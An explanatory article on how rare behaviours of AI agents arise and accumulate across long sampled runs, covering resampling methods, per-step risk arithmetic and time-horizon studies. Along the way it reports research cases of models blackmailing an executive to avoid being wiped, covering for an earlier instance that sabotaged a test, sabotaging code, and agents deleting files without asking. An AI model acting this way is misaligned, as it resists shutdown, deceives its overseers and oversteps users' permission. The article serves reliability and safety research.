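# Rare Behaviors in Long AI Agent Runs: Step-by-Step Sampling and Voting

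## How an agent's run is sampled from a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it computes the probability of each possible continuation, and the software around it uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. An AI agent uses the same kind of model to carry out a task. The model writes an action, such as a computer command, the software executes it and returns the result to the model, and the model writes the next action. A long task can involve thousands of actions, each determined partly by chance.

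An action rare enough to be missed in a test of a few dozen replies may still occur in a run of several thousand actions, so people who study the reliability and safety of agents are interested in rare behaviors. Whether such an action occurs depends partly on the model and partly on the software running the agent, which may sample each action once or compare several samples before acting.

### Tokens, samples and temperature

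Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given any text, it computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one, giving a probability distribution over the next token. For example, nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", while it spreads over a dozen colors after "My favorite color is".

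To produce text, the software draws one token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. This draw is called a sample. The software adds the token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the reply. A reply of several hundred words takes perhaps a thousand draws, and the whole reply is also called a sample. Early tokens affect the probabilities of later ones. For example, once a reply has opened with "No", words that justify a refusal become far more probable.

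Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of one leaves the model's distribution unchanged. A lower temperature moves probability toward the tokens that already had the most, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, a temperature of one half changes them to roughly 99, 1 and 0.01 percent, and a temperature of two changes them to roughly 70, 22 and 7 percent. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Some software also drops the least probable tokens before drawing, whatever the temperature.

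Rare behaviors can still occur at a temperature of zero. The model then always picks the highest-scoring token, but a different file name or an extra sentence earlier in the conversation can change which token that is, so a model that behaves one way on ninety-nine similar requests can behave another way on the hundredth. Commercial services are also not perfectly repeatable at zero, because small rounding errors depend on how the server groups the requests it processes together.

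### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The model itself only produces text, so other software has to recognize the commands in that text and execute them. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that work on long tasks, calls this software the harness.

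The harness runs a loop. It sends the model a text containing the user's instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies token by token, often reasoning first and then requesting an action, such as listing the contents of a folder. The harness carries out the action, adds the request and its output to the record, and repeats the loop. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of requesting an action, when the harness reaches a limit on time or cost, or when a person stops it.

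A *step* is one call to the model that yields one action, such as a command, a file edit or a message. A *run* is the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task; research papers often call it a trajectory. The *situation* at any step is everything the model sees when it produces that step: the instructions, the history and the latest observation. Because each action and its result are added to the history, no two steps of a run start from quite the same situation, and the model's distribution over actions at each step depends on which actions were sampled earlier.

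In a long run, the record can outgrow the amount of text the model can take in at once. A harness may then summarize or discard older material, as Chen and colleagues describe. The model continues from an abridged history, but all the effects of its earlier steps on the computer remain. At step 400, an agent may find an empty folder that it emptied itself at step 40, with no trace of this in the abridged history.

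The same agent given the same task will also produce a different run on another occasion. OpenAI encountered this when it tested new safeguards for a model that works for long periods, as it reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It replayed tasks in which the model had earlier taken unwanted actions, and cautioned that a replay might not lead to the same action, both because of randomness and because OpenAI could not rebuild the original environment exactly. A replay without the unwanted action is therefore weak evidence that the original failure is gone.

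### Disposition, mode and tail

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a software project, and the agent finds a folder of old files that nothing seems to use. It asks the user for permission to delete them 99 times out of 100, and deletes them without asking the other time. These numbers are illustrative, but agents often face this choice. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped work on its own, 11 percent of the stops were requests for approval or confirmation before an action.

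A *disposition* is the probability that a model shows a given kind of behavior in a given kind of situation. When the agent finds files that look unused, its disposition to delete them without asking is one in a hundred. Different texts can count as the same behavior. "Shall I remove these?" and "These look old, is it all right to delete them?" both ask for permission, and many different commands delete a file. The files, the project and the user's wording also vary, so a disposition is an average over many particular situations. The same average could come from, for example, a small chance in every situation or near certainty in a few unusual ones.

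Researchers estimate how likely a model is to behave a certain way by putting it in relevant situations, sampling its replies and counting how many show the behavior. They can't calculate this probability directly. They can inspect the probabilities of single tokens, but the probability of a behavior is the sum of the probabilities of every text that counts as an instance of it, and there are far too many such texts to list.

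The *mode* is the behavior that a model shows most often in a situation, which for this agent is asking before it deletes files. The *tail* consists of behaviors with a low but nonzero probability. It includes deleting the files without asking and rarer behaviors, such as moving them to another folder without mentioning it. Training can make an unwanted behavior much less probable but seldom makes it impossible, because the usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives every token a nonzero probability.

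The terms "mode" and "tail" don't imply that a behavior is good or bad. On a hard programming problem, the mode may be a repair that doesn't work, with the correct repair somewhere in the tail, and a user would want a system that brings out the model's rare behavior. The mode also doesn't have to account for most of what the model does. If an agent asks in 40 percent of cases, leaves the files alone in 35 percent and deletes them in 25 percent, its mode is asking, even though it does something else 60 percent of the time.

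### Parallel and sequential sampling

A designer who can afford many samples from a model can use them in two quite different ways.

In parallel sampling, the software sends the model the same situation many times and collects the replies, none of which influences another. It then applies an *aggregation rule*, which turns the samples into one action or answer. The most familiar rule is the majority vote, which takes whatever more than half of the samples propose. If a hundred parallel samples of the coding agent consider the folder of old files, about ninety-nine will propose asking the user a question and about one will propose deletion. Under a majority vote, the harness asks the question and deletes nothing. If the harness instead carries out any deletion that even one sample proposes, it will probably delete the files.

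In sequential sampling, the software draws one sample, carries it out and builds the next situation from the result, as the ordinary agent loop does. Suppose a single agent working through a large project comes across a hundred such folders and draws once at each. If the draw at the sixty-third folder is a deletion, there are no other samples to outvote it, and the files are gone before the next step begins. Later steps start from a project without those files and a history that contains the deletion. The agent may notice the error and restore the files from a backup. It may also treat the deletion as a precedent and stop asking, or write new code assuming the files were never needed.

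When a model draws a hundred samples in parallel, it answers the same prompt each time, but when it draws them in sequence, it answers a hundred different prompts, and its earlier answers shape the later prompts. A designer therefore learns little from the number of samples without knowing how the system combines them.

The harm a stray draw does also depends on whether it can be undone. Discarding a parallel sample wastes only a little computation, but a sequential draw changes something outside the model, and sometimes neither later steps nor a fresh run can reverse the change. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its public API and estimated that 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of the actions, and Anthropic had only a limited view of the systems its customers had built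 around the model.

Parallel sampling works as a filter only if several samples address the same situation and a rule chooses among them before any action takes effect. The common practice of running many agents at once is different. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that at peak times two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents simultaneously. Four agents with separate jobs are four sequential runs. No rule compares their actions, so each extra agent adds sampled actions that take effect and provides no check on the others.

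An agent system consists of a model, which is more likely to produce some behaviors than others, and a harness, which determines what happens to each sample. When does the whole system show the model's most likely behavior, and when does it show the rare ones?

### How long agents work unattended

These questions matter more in practice now that some agents work for days without supervision. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, Wesley ter Haar, an executive at the marketing agency Monks, says that some of the agency's runs last 36 to 48 hours unsupervised and that sizable projects can take several days. At one step a minute, a 36-hour run has more than two thousand steps. Ter Haar also says that coding agents worked for that long without mistakes, though this claim calls for caution because he is describing his own company's work. He says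 the agents test their code against written requirements and review one another's work.

Most agent runs are far shorter than the two-day run. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell back somewhat. These figures cover interactive sessions, in which a user converses with the agent, and they predate the newest models. They suggest that the two-day run was an extreme case at the start of 2026, and it may well still be one.

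METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These times indicate how difficult a task is, but the agent may need far less time, or more, to do it. For rare behavior, the relevant numbers are instead how many steps the agent takes and how many of them go ahead without a check.

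Anthropic's data show fairly clearly that users approve fewer actions in advance as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, so a person can stop a sampled action before it takes effect. New users turned this approval off entirely in roughly 20 percent of their sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for beginners. But an interruption usually comes after an action, which is too late to prevent a deletion.

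Automatic screening can take the person's place. According to Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screens every action before it takes effect. The screening blocked only about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, but that was still over 21,000 actions. These figures don't show how many of the blocked actions would have done harm, or how many harmful ones the screening let through.

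## Three ways a behavior can be rare

Suppose a coding agent deletes files without asking in 1 percent of its steps. A log of 1,000 runs, each 100 steps long, then contains about 1,000 such deletions. Quite different mechanisms could have produced them.

In *case A*, the behavior has a 1 percent chance of occurring in every situation. The agent deletes files one time in a hundred whatever it is working on, and each deletion in the log happened by chance.

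In *case B*, 1 percent of situations always produce the behavior and the rest never do. For example, the agent deletes files whenever the disk is nearly full and at no other time.

In *case C*, 1 percent of runs show the behavior at every step and the rest never show it. Ten of the thousand runs therefore consist entirely of deletions. Something at the start of those ten runs, such as a sentence in the agent's first reasoning that described its job as clearing out the project, led the agent to delete at every step.

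These cases are idealized. A real agent might combine them, deleting files half the time when the disk is nearly full and once in ten thousand steps otherwise. But the pure cases show that behaviors with the same average rate can add up differently over a long run.

A reader can identify case C from the log alone, because all the deletions fall in ten runs, but can't tell case A from case B. If nearly full disks turn up at random, the deletions scatter through the log just as chance draws would.

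Case C also resembles case B in that, fifty steps into a run full of deletions, the history of fifty deletions is itself a situation that nearly always produces another. But in case B the situation comes from the task or the computer, so a new run on the same task will encounter it again, whereas in case C it comes from the agent's own early output, so a new run will probably go another way.

### Where each case comes from

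Case A comes from chance in sampling. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled many replies to the same request and measured the share that showed an unwanted behavior, which they call the request's elicitation probability. Many requests had a probability above zero but below 1 percent. Even a request that the model nearly always refused could sometimes get it to give useful instructions for making a dangerous substance. But much of the total risk often came from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the models they tested showed both case A and case B.

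Training can leave such chances in place. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) describes moments when a coding agent might act proportionately or disproportionately, for example by skipping a check it ought to make, and is equally likely to complete the task either way. Training that rewards only the final result gives both actions the same average reward, so it doesn't make the worse one rarer.

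In case B, unusual inputs and pressures produce the behavior. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's funding email, and left a document among the files showing that the company's main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model added warnings to 65 percent of the emails to new investors, 88 percent of those to the board and 11 percent of those to landlords. When a harmless document replaced the original, the rate fell to zero. These rates differ so much that an average over all the versions would not represent any of them.

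*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used constructed high-stakes scenarios to bring out behavior such as sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Such experiments show that a situation can produce a behavior, but they don't measure how often that situation arises in ordinary work.

Other errors need no special trigger. *MiRL* (2026) ran an agent twice in each of 2,017 command-line environments. The agent's errors clustered in a few types, and the four most common appeared across many environments. Many rarer types were specific to particular environments.

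Case C requires something that persists, usually text in the agent's history. Singh and colleagues gave several models a math test along with a note, supposedly from an earlier instance of the same model, which admitted to making the test too easy so that nobody could assess the models for use in weapons. Asked whether anything looked suspicious, DeepSeek R1 answered no in 46.9 percent of runs, but in only 7.4 percent when the researchers attributed the tampering to a human whistleblower instead. In its reasoning, the model often argued that it should stay consistent with its earlier self. Because the researchers wrote the history themselves, the result shows how strongly a history can influence a model, not how often agents create such histories on their own.

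Models can be much less consistent without a record. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) branched games of hangman from the same point and checked whether the branches agreed. GPT-OSS 120B was consistent in 8 to 18 percent of cases without private notes, and in 94 to 100 percent with private reasoning or a written memory.

A chance event can therefore start a persistent pattern. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) studied groups of agents that remember one another's choices. It recorded both the probability of each choice and the choice the software drew, but only the drawn choices entered the other agents' memories. So an unlikely draw in one agent, as in case A, becomes a fixed part of what the other agents see.

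### Resampling as a test

To find out which case a behavior belongs to, a researcher restores everything the model had seen before the step where it occurred and samples that step many times. The researcher then does the same for steps where the behavior didn't occur, and finally reruns the whole task several times.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample a mid-run step that showed the behavior, 100 times | About 1 sample shows it | All 100 show it | All 100 show it |
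| Resample a step that did not show it, 100 times | About 1 shows it | None | None |
| Restart the same task, 100 times | Scattered through the new runs | Returns wherever the same situation recurs | Fills about 1 new run |

Resampling a step that showed the behavior gives far more information per sample than resampling a step that went well. If the agent deletes the files in ten out of ten resamples, case A is practically impossible. But if the behavior has a 1 percent chance of occurring at a step that went well, 100 resamples will miss it about 37 percent of the time.

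There is also a compact mathematical form of this test. Write *p* for the chance of the behavior in a given situation. The average of *p* is 0.01 in all three cases, and the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with that average is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. This variance is the sum of two parts:

- the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is the variation among samples from the same situation;
- the variance of *p* itself, which is the variation among situations.

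In case A, the first part is 0.0099 and the second is zero. In cases B and C, the first part is zero and the second is 0.0099. The variation among situations splits further into variation between runs and variation within a run. In case C, all of it is between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies the same kind of decomposition to test answers, with separate parts for question difficulty, prompt wording and variation between repeated runs.

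The shares of variance due to prompts and to repeated sampling differ considerably between behaviors. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) reports that prompts accounted for about 36 percent of the variance in originality and repeated sampling from one model for about 11 percent. For fluency, prompts accounted for about 4 percent and sampling for about 34 percent. Most of the rest came from the choice of model.

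*Divergent Paths* (2026) applied nested resampling to agents that gather evidence about a patient and then give a diagnosis. For each model, it took 20 scenarios with mixed results, ran each ten times, and resampled the final diagnosis ten times per run, for 2,000 diagnoses. The steps before the diagnosis mostly determined whether it was correct. But in a substantial minority of the weaker models' runs, the resampled diagnoses were correct close to half the time. So the same agent's outcome can be nearly fixed before the diagnosis in one run and still open in another.

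Resampling doesn't show which feature of a situation matters, so researchers edit the situation and sample again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *Would This Change Your Answer?* Their system draws 30 responses to each prompt, looks for unexpected behavior, and runs 5 to 15 experiments that each change the prompt and measure again how often the behavior occurs. In one case, it traced a coding error to misleading parameter names. The method suits behaviors that a prompt brings out fairly often, since 30 responses would miss a 1 percent behavior about three times in four.

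Editing one feature at a time can also miss a real cause. When Singh and colleagues changed the company's location in the funding email from Myanmar to Sweden, Kimi K2.5's rate of warnings fell by only 6 percentage points, not a significant change. After they removed several other reasons for concern, the same edit lowered the rate by 16 points, from 19 percent to 3.

Small differences in rate need particular care because measurements can drift between sessions. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a gap of 0.083 between two versions of a model shrank to 0.002 when researchers measured both in the same session. Drift that large would hide a behavior that occurs 1 percent of the time.

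### Resampling from the middle

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resampled from points inside a single reply. It studied models that reason in writing before they act, in a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that its company will wipe it at five o'clock and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some replies threaten to expose him. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They cut each piece off before every sentence in turn and had the model write the rest 100 times from each cut, at a temperature of 0.7. Another model sorted the results into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

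The researchers measured a sentence's importance by comparing the results when the sentence was kept with the results when the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Models often return to an idea a few sentences after losing it, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer came back, and counted the attempts.

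Sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed the results (a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, mattered more. The written plan seems to settle what the reply does, while the talk of survival seems more incidental. Macar and colleagues caution that this doesn't rule out a self-preservation motive that the model's text doesn't show.

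They also inserted new sentences, such as ones expressing doubt. Sentences resampled from the model at that point usually changed its plan more than handwritten ones did. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no effect on the plan in 24.5 percent of cases, compared with 11.4 percent for resampled ones. A researcher who tests a model with handwritten text may therefore underestimate how easily its reasoning can change.

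A turn can also be gradual. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, then added its reasoning, one sentence at a time, to a prompt without the hint. The more reasoning the prompt included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

The study chose its blackmail traces because they ended in blackmail, so the experiments show where in a trace the behavior becomes likely but not how rare it is. They also require 100 continuations per sentence and cover only a few scenarios.

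Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied a similar approach to whole agent runs. They had a coding agent attempt each of 150 programming tasks eight times. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28, so success depended largely on the task, as in case B. The researchers then took 47 failed runs from tasks with mixed results, restored the files and history to their state after various steps, and let the agent continue with fresh random draws, about 331 times per run. They estimated the chance of success from each point as the share of continuations that succeeded.

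In 17 of the runs, a single drop made up at least half of the lost chance of success. In the other 30, the chance fell gradually over several steps. The largest drop typically came 28 percent of the way through, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. On one task, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from before it searched the wrong part of the code, and in none of 32 from after. These runs resemble case C in that an early wrong idea guided everything after it, although the behavior here is task failure rather than misconduct.

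Reading the record was a poor substitute for resampling. When four strong language models read the failed runs and named the first mistake, only 7 of their 162 answers matched the step with the largest drop. Resampling also has limits. In simulations, the full procedure identified the exact step only 28 percent of the time, and the researchers could faithfully rebuild only about three quarters of the runs they tried.

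### Two hard cases

At temperature zero, the chance of a behavior in any given situation is either zero or one, apart from rounding errors, so case A disappears. In case C, a restart under identical conditions repeats the same run, so the early turn becomes a fixed response to the task. Case B remains because new situations keep arising in a long run.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a pure case of this, in which all the randomness lay in the inputs. They ran small language models at temperature zero on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of several kinds, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. They then picked out tokens that a model produced at frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Repeating one of those inputs would have given the same output every time, so a tester has to vary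 the inputs to find such outputs.

A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the model's most common behavior either. Suppose that 70 percent of sampled replies ask for permission, with many different opening words, while 30 percent begin with the same delete command. If no single opening word for a question has more than 20 percent of the probability, always choosing the most likely token will delete the files. A test at temperature zero may also hide behavior that appears at higher settings. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that such tests underestimate rare but dangerous replies. Their paper is openly polemical, but this point follows from how temperature works.

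A model might also keep a behavior rare deliberately, in which case resampling would measure how often the behavior appears without explaining why.

### Character or noise

Case A gives the strongest reason to call a 1 percent behavior noise. The step that deleted the files started from the same kind of situation as 99 steps that didn't, so there is no special circumstance and perhaps no motive either. The model's explanation may not help, since the sentences about survival in *Thought Branches* had little effect on the blackmail. *Model Incrimination* uses six test environments built on the premise that a concerning action doesn't by itself establish bad intent, because confusion can produce the same action.

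The first reason to call a rare behavior part of a model's character is that its rate is a property of the model. Measuring the rate again under the same conditions should give about the same figure, and another model may have a different one. In the funding email experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 never raised the concerns that Kimi K2.5 raised in 65 percent of runs. Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model is a distribution over replies rather than a fixed function, which makes its rare replies as much a part of it as its most common one.

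The content of the rare acts matters as well as their rate. If a cashier's occasional mistakes in giving change always favor the cashier, they suggest dishonesty rather than carelessness. Likewise, an agent whose rare errors all widen its own access gives more cause for suspicion than one whose rare errors are scattered among harmless and harmful actions. A single incident can't show such a pattern, but a collection of resampled ones might.

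Case B comes closest to what people usually mean by character. People call someone unreliable under pressure even if pressure is rare, and an agent that always deletes files when the disk is nearly full has a similar trait with a specific trigger. A majority vote can suppress the stray draws of case A, but it would reproduce this trait. In case C, whether the behavior counts as character depends on whether one is describing the model or the run. The model has a 1 percent chance of falling into the behavior, but a user whose run has done so has an agent that deletes files at every step.

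## How a small chance per step adds up over a long run

An agent in case A deletes files without asking at one step in a hundred, whatever it is working on. Call this per-step rate *p*. The chance that a given step passes without a deletion is 1 − *p*. If the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances at another, the chance that two steps both pass without a deletion is (1 − *p*)^2. For a run of *T* steps it is (1 − *p*)^*T*. The chance of at least one deletion somewhere in the run is therefore

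1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

With a rate of 1 percent and 100 steps, this comes to 63.4 percent.

When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is nearly e^(−*p*), so the formula is close to 1 − e^(−*pT*). This approximation depends only on *pT*, which is also the average number of deletions per run. When *pT* is well below one, the chance of at least one deletion is roughly *pT*. It is about 63 percent when *pT* is one and 95 percent when *pT* is three.

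| Per-step rate | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The chance adds up the same way when the steps are spread across many runs. If a thousand agents each take a thousand steps, they take a million steps in total, so a behavior with a one-in-a-million chance per step has a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once.

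The average wait for the first deletion, *W*, is 1/*p* steps. The agent takes one step, and with probability 1 − *p* that step deletes nothing and the wait starts again, so *W* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*p*. At a rate of 1 percent, the average wait is 100 steps, but half of runs have a deletion by step 69, and 37 percent get through the first 100 steps without one. An agent that has already taken 500 steps without a deletion still has an average wait of 100 more steps.

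### Clustering within runs

The earlier log covers 1,000 runs of 100 steps each, with about 1,000 deletions in total. In case A, about 634 runs contain at least one deletion, and those runs average 1.6 deletions each. The figures are the same in case B if each step independently has a 1 percent chance of encountering a nearly full disk. In case C, only 10 runs contain any deletions, and each contains 100.

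Correlation between steps doesn't change the average number of deletions per run, which stays at *pT*. This average equals the share of runs affected multiplied by the average number of deletions in each affected run. So if one deletion makes others in the same run more likely, affected runs have more deletions on average, and fewer runs are affected.

Case B can also produce clusters, because a disk that is nearly full at one step will probably still be nearly full at the next. Suppose a run consists of ten stretches of ten steps, and the disk is nearly full throughout 1 percent of stretches. Then about 9.6 percent of runs are affected, and these average 10.5 deletions each. Differences in rate between runs have a similar effect. If half of all runs have a rate of 2 percent and the rest have a rate of zero, the average is still 1 percent, but only 43 percent of runs are affected. When each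 run has its own constant rate, using the average rate in the formula gives the largest possible share of affected runs.

How much clustering matters depends on the harm. If the first deletion destroys the only copy of the user's data, the share of affected runs matters most, and clustering lowers it. If each occurrence wastes a dollar, the expected loss is the same in all three cases, although in case C it falls on very few users. Real agents fall somewhere between these cases, depending on how much one occurrence raises the chance of another.

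### Steps with different rates

The rate of a rare behavior can vary from step to step. For example, an agent that is reading a file has little opportunity to delete one. If the rate at step *t* is *p_t*, the chance that the behavior occurs at least once in the run is one minus the product of (1 − *p_t*) over all steps. This is approximately 1 − e^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of the rates.

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps. At 990 of them the agent reads files or runs tests, and each step has a one in a million chance of an unwanted deletion. At the other ten it tidies folders, and the chance is one in a hundred per step. The total risk is just under 10 percent, and the ten tidying steps account for 99 percent of it. If a person checks those ten steps and catches every unwanted deletion, the risk falls to about 0.1 percent. Halving the number of reading and testing steps instead would make almost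 no difference.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent its last 81 turns waiting for an answer. The run had 98 actions, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. This is a single example, but it illustrates why the number of steps alone can be a poor measure of a run's risk.

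### Correctable errors and irreversible actions

If the agent notices that it has deleted the wrong files and restores them from a backup, the deletion does no lasting harm. Let *c* be the probability that a later step corrects an error before anything else depends on it. The effective rate, which counts only lasting errors, is *p*(1 − *c*). With *p* at one in 1,000 and *c* at 90 percent, the effective rate is one in 10,000, and the chance of at least one lasting error in 1,000 steps is 9.5 percent, compared with 63 percent without correction.

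For an irreversible action, *c* is zero and the full rate applies. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agent actions on its public API were irreversible, which would imply about eight in a typical run of 1,000 steps. If one in a hundred irreversible actions were unwanted, about 8 percent of these runs would include at least one unwanted irreversible action.

The value of *c* depends on whether the agent notices the error and whether its repair works. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Errors typically entered about 18 percent of the way through a run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. These figures can't be used to estimate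 *c*, because the study left out runs that recovered and succeeded. Another limitation is that a language model did the annotation. The results do show that an agent can have the information it needs to correct an error and still not use it.

Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state would have been enough to recover in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent also does not undo its effects on other systems, and may repeat them. A payment service can often recognize a repeated request by its identifier and ignore it, but a language model writes each request anew, so the second may not match the first and the service may pay twice.

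Correcting repeated failures can also lengthen a run, for example from twenty operations to eighty, and each extra step is another chance for something rare to happen.

### The argument that errors must compound

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same arithmetic to argue that language models could not reliably produce long answers. One of his slides for a debate at New York University was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the tokens before it. If each token has some chance of leading away from a correct answer, and the model can't recover, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with length.

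The exponential follows from the assumptions, but it doesn't show that long tasks are out of reach. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the same formula implies that small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer runs. If a model gets each step right with probability *a* and never corrects an error, its chance of completing the run falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*a*) steps. At 99 percent accuracy, the chance falls to one half after 69 steps, at 99.9 percent after 693, and at 99.99 percent after about 6,900. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent would hardly show on a short test, but it makes the feasible run ten times as long.

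LeCun's argument also rests on doubtful assumptions. Models sometimes correct their errors, and many tokens have little effect on whether the answer is right. The argument is still a useful warning about steps that the agent can neither check nor reverse.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy stays constant from turn to turn. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, that chance would have been 86 percent.

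Accuracy fell partly because the history grew longer and partly because it included the model's own errors, which made further errors more likely. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the second effect. On a related test, with all the additions in a single reply, GPT-5 did 2,176 additions with at least 80 percent of its totals correct. If the errors were independent, that would mean about one error per 10,000 additions. The task is artificial, though, and a model could in principle do some of the additions in parallel.

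### Half-lives and time horizons

METR's task data offer a broader test, although they measure task failure rather than any particular rare behavior. METR's suite has 228 software tasks, and a model's time horizon is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes with 50 percent probability (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. The time horizon is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks might consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed.

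This model predicts that tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time are about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Human results fit less well. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6 percent success at six hours and 0.4 percent at twelve, but their success rate at twelve hours was still above 20 percent.

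Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis that used a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*), in which *t* is the length of the task and *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is one and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below one. The estimates of *k* were below one for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord also warned that the data are weak evidence about very high reliability. The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the task length at which an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve.

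The failure rate measured across many tasks can fall with task length even if it doesn't fall within any single task, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1 percent chance of failure per minute and the other half 10 percent. Agents would complete about 63 percent of ten-minute tasks and 27 percent of one-hour tasks. Someone who assumed a single constant rate would predict from the ten-minute result that agents complete only 6 percent of the one-hour tasks. Seeing 27 percent instead, they might conclude that agents become more reliable as they go, although the rate within each task never changes.

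Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's success curves can't show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task, and turns to repeated runs of the same task instead. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as hard as succeeding once at a one-hour task. If the rate falls during the task, two successes at 30 minutes are as hard as one success at a task longer than an hour. If it rises, they are as hard as one success at a task shorter than an hour.

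Zhao found no convincing sign of a falling rate in METR's data. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, the results suggested a rising rate. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and disappeared when Zhao used only tasks timed with actual people. The method also assumes that a short task behaves like the opening part of a long one, which the data can't test because no task appears at two lengths. If longer tasks are also harder, that could produce the same pattern as a rising error rate.

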